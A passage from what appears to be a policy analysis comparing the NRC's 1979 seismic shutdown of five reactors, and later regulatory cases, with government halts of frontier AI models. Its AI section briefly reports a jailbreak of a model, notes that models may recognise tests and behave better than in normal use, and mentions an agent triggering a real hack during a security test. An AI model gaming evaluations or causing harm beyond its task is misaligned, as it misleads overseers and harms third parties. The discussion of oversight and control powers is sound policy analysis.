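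Shao also described a conventional power station in Nicaragua that had survived an earthquake a few years earlier almost intact. The station had not been designed for earthquakes, and the shaking exceeded 0.2 g, which was stronger than the design earthquake for any of the five reactors. This was encouraging, but the survival of one station with different pipes and supports could not show that Beaver Valley's would hold.

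Tests in the 1980s gave much better evidence. The Electric Power Research Institute, the American utilities' research organisation, repeatedly shook a simple pipe system at three to five times the load the code allowed for the design basis earthquake. According to a summary released by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the pipe neither leaked nor collapsed, even when a support at its midpoint had failed. Snubbers held until the load reached two to four times their rating, and one rated at 500 pounds failed only at 1,900 pounds. The pipe's damping was 2 to 4 percent, higher than the NRC's rules assumed and well above the 0.5 to 1 percent used in the older designs.

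These results suggest that a sound pipe at 2.2 times its limit would probably have survived. The comparison is approximate because Beaver Valley's designers used an older piping code with different limits. The test with the failed support is particularly relevant, since engineers found supports missing or in the wrong place at several plants in 1979. But a simple test system has fewer weak points than a reactor's piping, and an intact pipe can still damage the pump or valve attached to it.

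A later EPRI programme produced more mixed results. *Experimental Data on Seismic Response of Piping Components* evaluates tests of 32 parts, each fixed at one end and shaken at about two to eight times the code's limit for the larger earthquake. The elbows performed remarkably well, but the lugs, small pieces of metal welded to a pipe so that a support can hold it, did poorly. Some parts could collapse, especially in systems with low natural frequencies, and a single very strong earthquake could crack a part through metal fatigue.

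The lugs matter because the NRC had expected the summation error to affect supports, restraints and welded attachments most. The error therefore put the most extra load on some of the parts with the least reserve. But even the lower end of the tested range was about twice the limit, so a lug that performed poorly in these tests might have survived a smaller overload.

Parts also behave differently in a whole system than on their own, because a yielding pipe can shift load to its neighbours. Researchers in a joint Japanese and American programme later tested large-scale piping systems on shaking tables, with shaking well above typical design levels. The NRC, which contributed analysis, said the programme aimed to measure the ultimate strength of nuclear piping and the margins in current design codes. However, the specimens represented pipes and supports as designed, and some of the supports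 in the 1979 plants did not match their drawings.

For supports and other equipment, the best early evidence is an NRC-sponsored study of the Zion plant in Illinois. *Subsystem Fragility* (Kennedy, Campbell and colleagues, 1981) estimated how much shaking each type of safety equipment could take, and concluded that equipment and supports designed for earthquakes could typically survive several times the design level. This was a median, so half of the items would fail at less than that. The estimate also assumed that the designers had calculated the loads reasonably well, and an error in the loads reduces the margin. If a support could take four times its design earthquake but the true load was 1.5 times the calculated one, it could take only about 2.7 times the design earthquake. If the true load was 2.5 times the calculated one, it could take only 1.6 times the design earthquake.

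The size of the error therefore matters greatly. Devanney calls the danger a tiny chance of a support failing, but he also writes that the faulty program made the earthquake loads one-third to one-sixth of their correct values. An error that large would have used up most or all of the reserve in the tests. In June 1979, William Russell put the typical increase in stresses from correcting the summation at no more than 50 percent. That figure supports Devanney's conclusion much better than Devanney's own does.

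### The 2011 earthquake at North Anna

In August 2011, a magnitude 5.8 earthquake struck near Mineral, Virginia, close to the two-reactor North Anna station. The company that owned Surry, by then renamed Dominion, also owned North Anna. Li and Manoly (2012), who worked at the NRC, reported that the shaking exceeded both of the station's design earthquakes but did no significant damage to its structures, systems or components. They took this as confirmation that American plants have substantial margins beyond their design.

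This is good evidence about a plant in reasonable condition, but weaker evidence about Surry as it stood in March 1979. North Anna was not among the reactors that the NRC had listed as having the summation error, and its owner had already been through the NRC's checks of valves, anchor bolts and as-built piping. According to Power Magazine's *No Damage to Safety-Related Equipment at North Anna from Quake, Dominion Says*, the company also said it had hardened the station against earthquakes in the 1990s. A brief earthquake can also exceed a design spectrum at some frequencies while putting little load on pipes that vibrate at others.

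Li and Manoly still wanted plants to recalculate their earthquake hazard, because scientists' view of it had changed since the plants were designed. After the Fukushima accident, also in 2011, the NRC required every operating plant to do so. Maine Yankee, which had the least favourable figures in 1979, was not included because it had closed in the 1990s. For the other sites, new hazard estimates can correct the return periods in the table, but they cannot show how strong the pipes were before the repairs.

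### From a broken pipe to a damaged core

A broken pipe does not necessarily damage the core, because other equipment may still supply water. Hart asked how the earthquake errors affected estimates of reactor risk. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission answered that the recently identified deficiencies in earthquake design had raised the chance of a core melt to three or four times the figure in the 1975 Reactor Safety Study. That study put the chance at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, so the new figure would be between about 1 in 6,700 and 1 in 5,000.

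The increase alone is between 1 and 1.5 in 10,000 a year. If it applied equally to all four reactors that lost generation, their outages together avoided between about a 1 in 6,900 and a 1 in 4,600 chance of a core melt. This is the closest thing to an official estimate of what the shutdown achieved, but it has little support. The commission did not explain how the factor was calculated or which deficiencies it covered, and inspectors had also found loose anchor bolts and missing supports in the same months.

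It would also imply that the plants were quite fragile. The yearly chance of an earthquake exceeding Surry's design basis was between 1 in 2,500 and 1 in 500, according to the commission's return periods based on response spectra. If weaker earthquakes did no harm, between 5 and 38 percent of those above the design basis would have had to melt the core. This is possible for a plant with faults in several safety systems, but hard to reconcile with the later tests of pipes.

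The commission cautioned that the data then available for such estimates did not cover severe earthquakes, so analysts first needed to review a plant's design thoroughly. They also needed better models of how earthquakes contribute to risk, and the commission had a large research programme under way. The starting figure was also uncertain. In January 1979, two months before the shutdown, the NRC (1979) had told its staff to use parts of the Reactor Safety Study only where the data and methods were good enough.

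A much more detailed study of Surry, *Analysis of Core Damage Frequency* (Bohn, Lambright and colleagues, 1990), was part of the NRC's update of the Reactor Safety Study. It combined models of how the plant's systems could fail with estimates of how often the ground would shake and how much shaking each component could withstand. It also allowed for one earthquake shaking all the backups at once. The average chance of core damage from earthquakes was 1 in 8,600 a year with hazard estimates from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and 1 in 40,000 with estimates from EPRI. The plant was the same in both calculations, so the nearly fivefold difference came entirely from the hazard estimates.

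The two most important accident sequences made up about two-thirds of the total risk, and both began with the loss of power from the grid. In the one that carried more of the risk, the earthquake also broke the tank that supplied the auxiliary feedwater pumps, and safety injection did not work because its own tank or the plant's emergency power had failed. In the other, the seals on the reactor coolant pumps lost their cooling, and water leaked past them. The accident that most concerned Denton, an earthquake breaking the main cooling pipes, was not among the leading causes of the risk.

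The higher estimate for this repaired plant, 1.16 in 10,000 a year, is about as large as the increase that the commission attributed in 1979 to design deficiencies. One plausible explanation is that the Reactor Safety Study underestimated the risk from earthquakes in general. In that case, much of the factor of three or four would have remained after the owners repaired the pipes, so the repairs removed less risk than the factor suggests.

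Bohn and colleagues could not measure the risk at Surry in March 1979, because they first visited in 1987, years after the owner had changed the supports. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) objects more broadly that risk assessments assume plants have no design problems, although hundreds come to light every year. Surry is a good example, because the Reactor Safety Study's reviewers had misjudged the fault that led to the shutdown.

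In *Evaluation of Potential Severe Accidents During Low Power and Shutdown Operations* (1994), Budnitz, Davis and colleagues examined what an earthquake could do to Surry during refuelling. They judged the plant's ability to withstand earthquakes to be excellent, well above its design basis, and about the same at full power as when shut down. They also described the site as one of the least seismically active in the United States.

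A study of the Surry reactors put the chance of core damage from earthquakes at less than 1 in a million a year for two stages of refuelling, when operators have partly drained the cooling circuit. Surry spends about 6.6 percent of its time in those stages. A reactor that stayed in them all year would have a chance of less than about 1 in 66,000, which is lower than either of the 1990 estimates for full power. Shutting a reactor down therefore reduces the danger from earthquakes but does not remove it, because the fuel still needs cooling.

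### The risk of waiting a month

Most of this evidence came too late for Denton to use. On 13 March he had the first bad results from Beaver Valley and a general knowledge of the margins in earthquake design. But the studies behind his 27 March estimates already existed, so his staff could have calculated how reliable the pipes needed to be.

At the higher end of those estimates, a site had a 1 in 200 chance each year of an earthquake stronger than its operating basis earthquake. That is 100 times the Reactor Safety Study's estimate of a reactor's yearly chance of a core melt, so if 1 in 100 such earthquakes melted the core, they would double the estimated risk. At the lower end, with a yearly chance of 1 in 2,000, they would double the risk if 1 in 10 melted the core.

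| Share of these earthquakes that melt the core | Added chance of a core melt per reactor in one month, at the higher end |
|---|---|
| All | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 24,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 240,000 |

The top row is an upper limit if weaker earthquakes did no harm, and nobody at the NRC seems to have thought the plants were that fragile. Although none of them tested the unrepaired plants, the later tests, the Surry studies and the experience at North Anna suggest the true share was low, probably nearer the bottom row than the top. If so, running the reactors for another month would have added little to the risk the NRC already accepted.

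In March, though, the staff had no tests showing that a pipe could survive loads several times its limit, and no estimate of how much the error had raised the loads. They could have calculated how rare the earthquakes were, but had no sound basis for choosing a row of the table.

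## Other reactors judged on analysis before any accident

Regulators have seldom ordered a working reactor to stop. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, counts only one enforcement order that shut down an operating plant in the NRC's 28-year history. The NRC issued it in 1987, after finding control room staff asleep on duty at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. The count is unreliable because it leaves out the orders of March 1979, which took three running reactors off the grid. Four later cases, in which a regulator or its staff had reason to think a reactor unsafe before any accident, give a better idea of how unusual the 1979 decision was.

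### Diablo Canyon 1

The NRC suspended Pacific Gas and Electric's licence for Diablo Canyon 1, on the Californian coast, 58 days after it was issued. The licence, dated 22 September 1981, allowed the company to load fuel and run tests at up to 5 percent of full power. Later that month, while answering an NRC request for information, the company found an error in the earthquake design of pipes and equipment inside the containment. It promised not to load fuel, and its recalculations turned up more errors. One resembled the valve problem at Beaver Valley. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *US panel spots key errors in A-plant's quake safety* (1981), engineers had apparently underestimated the weight of some safety equipment, so it might fall in a major earthquake.

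The commissioners suspended the licence on 19 November, with immediate effect. The NRC's *Order Suspending License* (1981) gave two reasons: parts of the plant might not withstand an earthquake, contrary to the company's licence application, and the company had apparently violated the quality-assurance rules. For example, it had not properly controlled the design information it exchanged with its earthquake consultant. Like Denton's orders, this was a show-cause order with 20 days to reply.

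Commissioner Thomas Roberts dissented. The reactor contained no fuel, and the company had promised in writing not to load any until the NRC's staff agreed. Roberts would have relied on that promise, added a condition to the licence, or offered a hearing first. He cited a 1978 decision in which the commission held that it must determine the size of a risk and choose a remedy in proportion to it, and that breaking a regulation does not by itself require suspension.

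Roberts was right that there was little immediate danger, because a core without fuel cannot melt. The principle he cited would have been a more serious obstacle in March 1979, when the NRC had no estimate of the risk.

The commissioners demanded a more independent check than the NRC had required in 1979, when Stone and Webster redid most of its own calculations. Outside firms had to review all the earthquake-related contract work from before June 1978 and repeat a sample of the calculations, with rules for enlarging the sample if they found problems. California's governor and the plant's opponents could comment on the choice of firms and the firms' plan.

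The review took far longer than the reanalysis of the five reactors. In October 1983 opponents were still asking the NRC to revoke the licence or continue the suspension. The commissioners did not make their final decision on a full-power licence until August 1984, in the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (1984).

The Economist's *Nuclear reactor's licence suspended after faults found* called this the first time the NRC had suspended a licence. That is true only if the 1979 orders do not count as licence suspensions. They suspended operation but left the licences otherwise in force.

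### Yankee Rowe

The dispute at Yankee Rowe in Massachusetts, then the country's oldest operating nuclear plant, was about its steel reactor vessel, a part that has no backup. Neutrons from the core gradually make this kind of steel brittle. If a pipe broke and the emergency pumps sent cold water into the hot vessel, a brittle vessel might crack, and water could then drain out faster than the pumps could replace it.

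Nobody knew how brittle the Yankee Rowe reactor vessel was. Its designers had put small metal samples inside for engineers to remove and test periodically, but workers took them all out in 1965 after vibration shook two loose. The owner, Yankee Atomic Electric, used data from a Belgian reactor instead. The vessel's steel also had an unusually coarse grain, so the standard formulas might not apply. Lochbaum's *Yankee Rowe and Reactor Vessel Safety* (2018) reports that some assumptions implied the vessel would last forever, while others implied it already lacked the required margin. Lochbaum was writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which had petitioned for the shutdown, but he quotes the NRC's internal papers, and the agency's press releases confirm how the dispute ended.

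In September 1990 an NRC engineer, Pryor Randall, wrote that some of the company's arguments were "sophistry". Three weeks after the petition of June 1991, the agency's director of reactor regulation replied that the vessel posed no undue risk, according to an NRC letter from that year. On 31 July the commissioners also refused to close the plant, but they barred it from running after 15 April 1992 unless the company had resolved the uncertainties. They told the company to make a vessel failure five to ten times less likely.

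The deadline is more defensible than Lochbaum allows when he ridicules it by asking, in effect, how a safe reactor could become unsafe 259 days later. Running the reactor for a shorter time carries less risk, and neutrons keep weakening the steel while it runs.

The company claimed in August that its plan would make failure 20 times less likely. The NRC's staff found that the plan required more than 99 percent reliability from the main coolant pumps, which mix the cold water with the hot. In cases where the pumps stopped, both sides calculated that vessel failure would be twice as likely. On 30 September the staff recommended a shutdown until the NRC was satisfied that the vessel had adequate margins.

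The commissioners were due to consider this on 2 October. The company stopped the reactor on 1 October, although its spokesman said it disagreed with the NRC's staff, according to the Deseret News' *N-power plant will comply with regulators, shut down* (1991). The NRC (1991) called the shutdown voluntary but announced that the plant could not restart without the commission's approval. Later that month the company gave up on an early restart so that it could inspect and sample the vessel, according to a second NRC press release (1991). In February 1992 the company retired the plant permanently, without having determined how strong the vessel was.

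### Davis-Besse

At Davis-Besse in Ohio, the NRC's staff drafted an order to stop the reactor and then agreed to wait. They were concerned about the nozzles, 69 metal tubes that pass through the reactor vessel's lid and hold the equipment that moves the control rods. In early 2001 the owner of Oconee 3 in South Carolina had found two nozzles with cracks running almost halfway around them. A nozzle that cracked far enough could shoot out of the lid and let cooling water escape through the hole. In August the NRC asked owners of the most susceptible plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or justify waiting. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until it refuelled the reactor at the end of March 2002.

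Samuel Collins, who held Denton's old post, sent the draft order to the NRC's executive director on 21 November. He wrote in the covering memorandum, *Issuance of an Order for Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station, Unit No. 1* (Collins 2001), that he intended to issue it. The case for the order relied on evidence from other plants, as Denton's had for four of the five reactors, but there was much more of it. Inspectors had found cracks at nine of the ten similar plants inspected recently, including all six of the other plants supplied by Babcock and Wilcox. FirstEnergy's inspectors had missed 24 of Davis-Besse's nozzles in 2000 and had never examined four of them.

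The plant's licence required it to shut down if coolant leaked through the vessel or its nozzles. Cracked nozzles would probably leak, but the staff believed they could not use this rule without proof of a leak, and nobody could get that proof without stopping the reactor. They based the draft on a potentially hazardous condition instead.

At the end of November the NRC asked FirstEnergy whether it could do anything to make the order unnecessary. The next day the company offered to shut down by 16 February. It also offered to run the reactor slightly cooler and to assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle failed. The NRC accepted within days. One of its officials told GAO that the measures were "window dressing", and the NRC later learned that the operator would have other duties too.

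The NRC staff estimated the risk of waiting, which their predecessors had not done in 1979. They put the yearly chance of a nozzle failure that released coolant at 1 in 50, and the chance that it would then damage the core at 1 in 370. Multiplying these gives an added risk of core damage of 1 in 18,500 a year, more than five times the increase at which the NRC would normally refuse to change a licence. The NRC put the risk for the seven extra weeks at 1 in 200,000, although scaling down the yearly risk gives about 1 in 140,000. GAO's consultants thought the estimate was probably too uncertain to be of much use, and criticised the staff for leaving out corrosion.

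Corrosion turned out to be the greater danger. In March 2002 FirstEnergy found three cracked nozzles and, beside one of them, a hole the size of a pineapple. Boric acid in the leaking coolant had eaten through the six-inch steel lid. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held back the water, and it had bulged and begun to crack. The NRC preliminarily estimated that the lid could have lasted another two to 13 months. The plant stayed shut for two years, at a cost of about $640 million.

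The NRC's inspector general concluded that the delay was largely meant to spare FirstEnergy expense, and that the agency had in effect demanded absolute proof of danger before it would act. The commissioners rejected both findings. Their chairman, Meserve (2003), replied in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* that the expert staff had agreed unanimously that the extra weeks posed no significant safety concern. The cracks were within the range the staff had predicted, and the staff had not known about the corrosion. GAO found no records that could settle the motive. It did interview an official who had favoured ordering a shutdown by the end of December.

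Meserve's point about hindsight was fair, since the hole does not show that the staff misjudged the cracks. But the NRC's inspectors had seen warning signs, including rust particles and boric acid clogging the air filters, and had not recognised what they meant. A December shutdown would probably have exposed the hole weeks earlier. The main reason to doubt this is a later analysis for FirstEnergy's insurance dispute, described by the NRC, which concluded that the hole could have formed in a few weeks, but the NRC's own inspection team thought the corrosion had gone on for at least four years.

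### Tricastin

The French nuclear safety authority, ASN, required the utility EDF to shut down the Tricastin nuclear plant in southern France while EDF repaired a canal embankment. EDF had found that a 400-metre stretch of the embankment might fail in the safe shutdown earthquake, the French equivalent of the design basis earthquake. Most of the site lies about six metres below the canal's normal water level.

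French engineers start from the worst earthquake in the region's historical record, assume it strikes close to the site, and add a margin to its magnitude. ASN's *Earthquake resistance of the Donzère-Mondragon canal embankment* gives the magnitude for Tricastin as 4.7 before the margin and 5.2 with it. EDF had shown that the embankment would survive the smaller earthquake but not the larger one. If the embankment failed, the flood would cut off power and cooling, and all four cores would melt within hours. Denton had worried about the same kind of common failure in 1979.

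Getting the evidence took ten years. IRSN, ASN's technical adviser, pointed out in 2007 that EDF knew too little about the ground in this stretch. EDF promised to investigate, but ASN had to ask again in 2011 and 2012, according to IRSN (2017). EDF reported the weakness on 18 August 2017. ASN gave the company a hearing on 26 September and ordered the shutdown the next day.

EDF had offered to put up a barrier of large bags of fill while it strengthened the embankment. The regulator, ASN, judged in its *Décision n° 2017-DC-0606* (2017) that this would not remove the short-term risk. EDF said publicly that it saw no need for a shutdown during the work. It argued that the embankment could survive an earthquake worse than any on record near the plant, according to ICIS's *Forced nuclear shutdown triggers EDF target revision, major increase in winter risk* (2017). Three reactors had stopped by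 30 September, and the fourth stopped on 3 October for refuelling already planned by EDF.

IRSN (2017) calculated that, with the reactors shut down and cold and their steam generators filled in advance, the cores in three of them would stay covered with water for about two and a half days after a flood. That would give emergency crews time to bring in pumps.

Further surveys found layers of sand that could liquefy, losing their strength and flowing when shaken. EDF widened the weakest part of the embankment with about 30 metres of fill, and ASN (2017) announced on 5 December that the reactors could restart. IRSN agreed that the embankment would now survive the required earthquake but found no proof that it would survive a stronger one. In 2019 ASN ordered more reinforcement, according to NucNet's *Regulator Orders Additional Work On Protective Dyke* (2019).

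### How unusual the 1979 order was

| Case | Was a written requirement breached? | Was the reactor running? | Ordered or negotiated? | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five reactors, 1979 | Yes at Beaver Valley, by calculation; assumed at the others | Three of the five | Ordered | 5 days from learning of the error to the order |
| Diablo Canyon 1, 1981 | Quality-assurance rules, according to the NRC; earthquake rules, possibly | No, and it had no fuel | Ordered | Under two months from the first error to the order |
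| Yankee Rowe, 1991 | Not established | Yes | Owner stopped before the commissioners met | One day after the staff's recommendation, but a year into the dispute |
| Davis-Besse, 2001–2002 | Probably, but unproven until the outage | Yes | Negotiated | 87 days from the draft order to the shutdown |
| Tricastin, 2017 | Yes, by the owner's own study | Yes | Ordered | 40 days from the owner's report to the order |

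At Tricastin, as in the NRC's order, a regulator shut down operating reactors against their owner's wishes because of an earthquake calculation. ASN had come close to this a year earlier, when it gave EDF three months to check five operating reactors for excess carbon in their steel. EDF had to schedule outages for the checks, according to EDF (2016).

Counting orders also understates how often regulators stop reactors. Yankee Rowe and Davis-Besse both shut down under pressure from the NRC, without an order. These four well-known cases don't show how many other owners have shut down reactors under pressure with less publicity.

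The NRC knew unusually little about the reactors it stopped in 1979. ASN had a study of the embankment and heard from EDF before deciding. Denton had corrected results only for Beaver Valley, which was already off power, and none for the three running reactors he shut down. No regulator in the other four cases ordered a running reactor to shut down immediately on evidence taken entirely from another plant.

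Davis-Besse is the closest case to the 1979 shutdown in the kind of evidence the NRC had. The NRC chose to wait, although it had results from ten similar plants, compared with one in 1979. The inference that a plant shared the problem found at similar plants was correct for Davis-Besse, where the nozzles were cracked, but wrong for Maine Yankee, where the reanalysis found no overstressed pipes.

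## What the case can show about halting AI on test results

No one writing on AI policy appears to have used the 1979 shutdown as a precedent. Several authors have drawn on nuclear licensing in general, mostly to argue that developers should need government approval before releasing frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) proposed licences for deploying the riskiest models and suggested that licences for developing them might also be useful, because a model can leak or be stolen before release. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) uses the NRC as one of its templates and notes that a reactor's builder needs both a construction permit and an operating licence. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI and compares reactor meltdowns with a takeover by AI that does not share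 human aims.

Other authors doubt parts of the model. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) cites American nuclear regulation as an example of officials trying to limit risk with specific rules. It argues that AI regulators know too little to do the same, and that developers should have to work out adequate safety practices under close oversight. *Certified Safe* (2024) supports approval before release but warns that a company could hide unfavourable results, or secretly use a model inside the firm without permission. Critics of nuclear regulation itself object more bluntly that it ignores cost. Devanney notes that oil rose from about $13 to $30 a barrel during 1979, the year of the shutdown.

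Most of this writing is about whether to allow a system's release. The five reactors already had their licences, and the reviewers who granted them had missed the error, so the 1979 case is more useful for studying how to stop something that a regulator has approved and the public already relies on.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The closest AI equivalent came in June 2026, when the US government forced two models out of service over a test finding. Anthropic, an American AI developer, had launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days earlier, according to Stan's *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Amazon researchers had reported a jailbreak, a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

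On 12 June the government sent Anthropic an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from both models. The letter gave no specific details of the national security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic cut off every user because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

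Anthropic called the action disproportionate. It had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor, already known software vulnerabilities. It found that other public models could discover them without any bypass. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

Denton's orders also took effect before the owners could reply and concerned harm that had not happened. But he told each owner what was wrong and what work the NRC wanted, whereas Anthropic had to infer the government's reasons.

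### A limit fixed in advance

In 1979 the utilities and the NRC disagreed about how dangerous the pipes were, but they shared a common limit, the piping code's allowable stress. Because that limit is well below the breaking point, a regulator can act when the stress on a pipe exceeds it, while the pipe probably still has some strength in reserve.

Fable 5 had no agreed limit of this kind. Anthropic's statement emphasised that no tester had found a *universal* jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of the model's hacking abilities. The company suspected that no developer could yet make a model perfectly resistant, so by its own standard a narrow bypass was to be expected. The government evidently thought the flaw serious enough to justify a halt. The two sides could have agreed on every test result and still disagreed about what to do, because nobody had settled how much resistance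 was enough.

Writing such limits for AI is difficult. A limit on size would soon be out of date. *Certified Safe* notes that the best model of 2021, with 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), performed worse than a late 2023 model with 7 billion. A list of forbidden capabilities, one of the options in *From Principles to Rules*, looks more durable. But each capability would need a standard test and a threshold low enough to leave a margin. That margin would be partly guesswork, because engineers can measure the margin for pipes by bending them until they break, but nobody can safely do the same with an AI system that might help cause a catastrophe.

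### From a test result to a danger

The NRC also had an accepted way to calculate the stress in a pipe, and Brookhaven could check the results independently. Two competent engineers using the same model of a pipe should get nearly the same answer.

Two teams looking for jailbreaks may get very different results, because success depends on their ingenuity as well as on the model. Before Fable 5 launched, Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. Amazon's researchers still found a bypass that the government considered serious.

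The 1979 calculations both understated and overstated the risk. SHOCK 2 passed pipes that should have failed, and the first corrected results from Beaver Valley then made Maine Yankee look worse than it was. An AI test can give false reassurance if nobody tries a prompt that exposes the problem. It can also mislead in a way that pipe calculations cannot, because a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in normal use.

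False alarms are possible too. A model that explains how to attack a computer system adds little danger if the attacker could get the same help elsewhere, even if the explanation sounds dangerous. Anthropic made this argument about the Fable 5 demonstration. It had an obvious interest in the conclusion, but others could check the claim by giving the same task to other public models.

If Anthropic was right, the order also raised the question Gilinsky had asked about the reactors, which was whether the regulator was applying a consistent standard to all of them. Taking one model offline does little good if rival models can do the same thing. Washington also asked, rather than ordered, OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The NRC had made a similar distinction when it ordered five reactors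 to shut down but reached agreements with the owners of others.

### Access to the evidence

Regulators of AI depend on evidence that developers hold, as the NRC did when Stone and Webster would not send out its computer runs. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission has been able to demand access to frontier models since 2 August 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. On 1 September it sent its first information requests, to more than 30 companies, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. The Commission's evaluation unit has 36 people, about one for each company.

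The Act may also apply to models that a company never releases, as Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*. That would partly address the concern in *Certified Safe* about secret internal use, provided the Commission learned that the model existed.

The utilities in 1979 knew which calculations to redo, but when the government issued the June order, it did not explain its evidence to the company it was shutting down. A developer cannot easily repair a fault, or show that it is harmless, without knowing what the regulator thinks the fault is.

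Another question is who does the testing. Anthropic has drafted an AI safety bill and circulated it in Congress. Under the draft, outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI objects that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

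In 1979 the NRC let Stone and Webster redo most of the firm's own calculations, which looks worse than letting a company pay for the tests of its AI. This was tolerable because Brookhaven could repeat a sample of the calculations. An AI regulator that could rerun an evaluator's tests would have less reason to worry about who had paid for them.

### Powers to stop a model at the end of 2026

| Power | Status | Grounds for a halt | Who decides |
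|---|---|---|---|
| NRC show-cause order | In force in 1979 | Public health, interest or safety requires it, or a wilful violation | The NRC |
| US export controls | Used in June 2026 | National security | The Commerce Department |
| EU AI Act | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | "Extreme cases", according to the Commission | The European Commission |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in Congress | A "loss-of-control scenario" | The Department of Homeland Security |
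| Anthropic's draft bill | Draft, under revision | A foreseeable and imminent risk of great harm | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions it |

The **EU AI Act** gives one authority the powers closest to the NRC's. It can inspect a model, demand changes and take it off the market. The Act's obligations for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 11 September 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" if necessary (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He was answering a question about incidents involving OpenAI's agents,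 AI systems that carry out tasks on their own.

The procedure is gentler than Denton's. Under the Act as the EU adopted it in 2024, the Commission "requests" a restriction or recall and can fine a company that does not comply. It may first open a structured dialogue, where the company can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. Davis-Besse's owner avoided an order in a similar way, by offering measures that one NRC official dismissed as window dressing.

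California and New York enacted frontier AI laws in 2025. The laws rely on published safety plans, incident reports and fines, and neither gives a regulator the NRC's power to order an immediate halt. Anthropic's draft would override some state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The company has told lawmakers it will rewrite that part.

Two members of the House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Homeland Security could order a shutdown if a model carried out a risky action that its developer had not intended, Rozen (2026) reported in *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*. Because the model must already have done something,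 a calculation like the one at Beaver Valley, made before any pipe had failed, would not seem to qualify. An action during a test might. The sponsors announced the bill days after an OpenAI agent had triggered a real hack of another company during a security test.

Two other bills rely more on audits and penalties. The FRONTIER Act, also from July, would require independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments of catastrophic risk from the largest developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In September, Senators Schatz and Warner proposed an AI Safety Board and civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A single fine of that size is small compared with the cost of keeping Surry 1 idle, which was about $340,000 a day in 1979, or well over $1 million in today's money.

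### Whether to prove danger before the halt

Denton stopped the five reactors first, and the owners then had to prove the reactors were safe. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could suspend a model only after persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model.

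Denton would probably have lost under this standard. A reactor meltdown could easily have cost more than $1 billion, but the chance of even the smaller design earthquake in a given month was well below one in a thousand, so few judges would have called the danger imminent. The draft's standard also depends on harm to the public, whereas the piping code limited the stress in a pipe. A test may show that a model can help with one step in making a biological weapon, but someone must still argue that this help would lead to 50 casualties. Denton would have faced the same problem if he had needed to forecast injuries instead of comparing a stress with its limit.

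The draft standard would also have blocked the shutdown order for Davis-Besse. The NRC put the risk of waiting seven weeks there at 1 in 200,000 while acid was eating through the reactor's lid. In cases like these, the best evidence may be available only after the halt. Shakeel Hashim similarly criticised the draft in Transformer for making it much harder to block a model than the FRONTIER Act would.

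There is still a good case for limiting an official's power to act alone. The five shutdowns cost about $160 million and probably reduced risk very little. Maine Yankee was shut down for 70 days even though an earthquake would not have overstressed its piping. The order against Fable 5 shows that a government can halt a widely used product without telling its maker exactly why. Anthropic's draft might have prevented that order, depending on how the final text treated export controls, so the company has a direct interest in the rule it proposes.

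In the 1990s the NRC adopted a procedure that lets an owner promptly challenge whether an order should take effect immediately. This is a better model than either Denton's order or Anthropic's draft. A similar procedure for AI would let a regulator act on an alarming test result but require the regulator to show its evidence within days.

### The way back into service

Denton's orders required reanalysis and any necessary repairs before the reactors could restart. The NRC later relaxed some conditions, but an engineer could still tell from the calculations whether a pipe was ready.

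Anthropic and the US government negotiated the conditions for bringing back Fable 5. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security problems, tell officials about malicious use, and contribute to standards for later models, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. These are promises about future conduct, not tests that the model had to pass. But the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model, so there may have been technical criteria that neither side announced.

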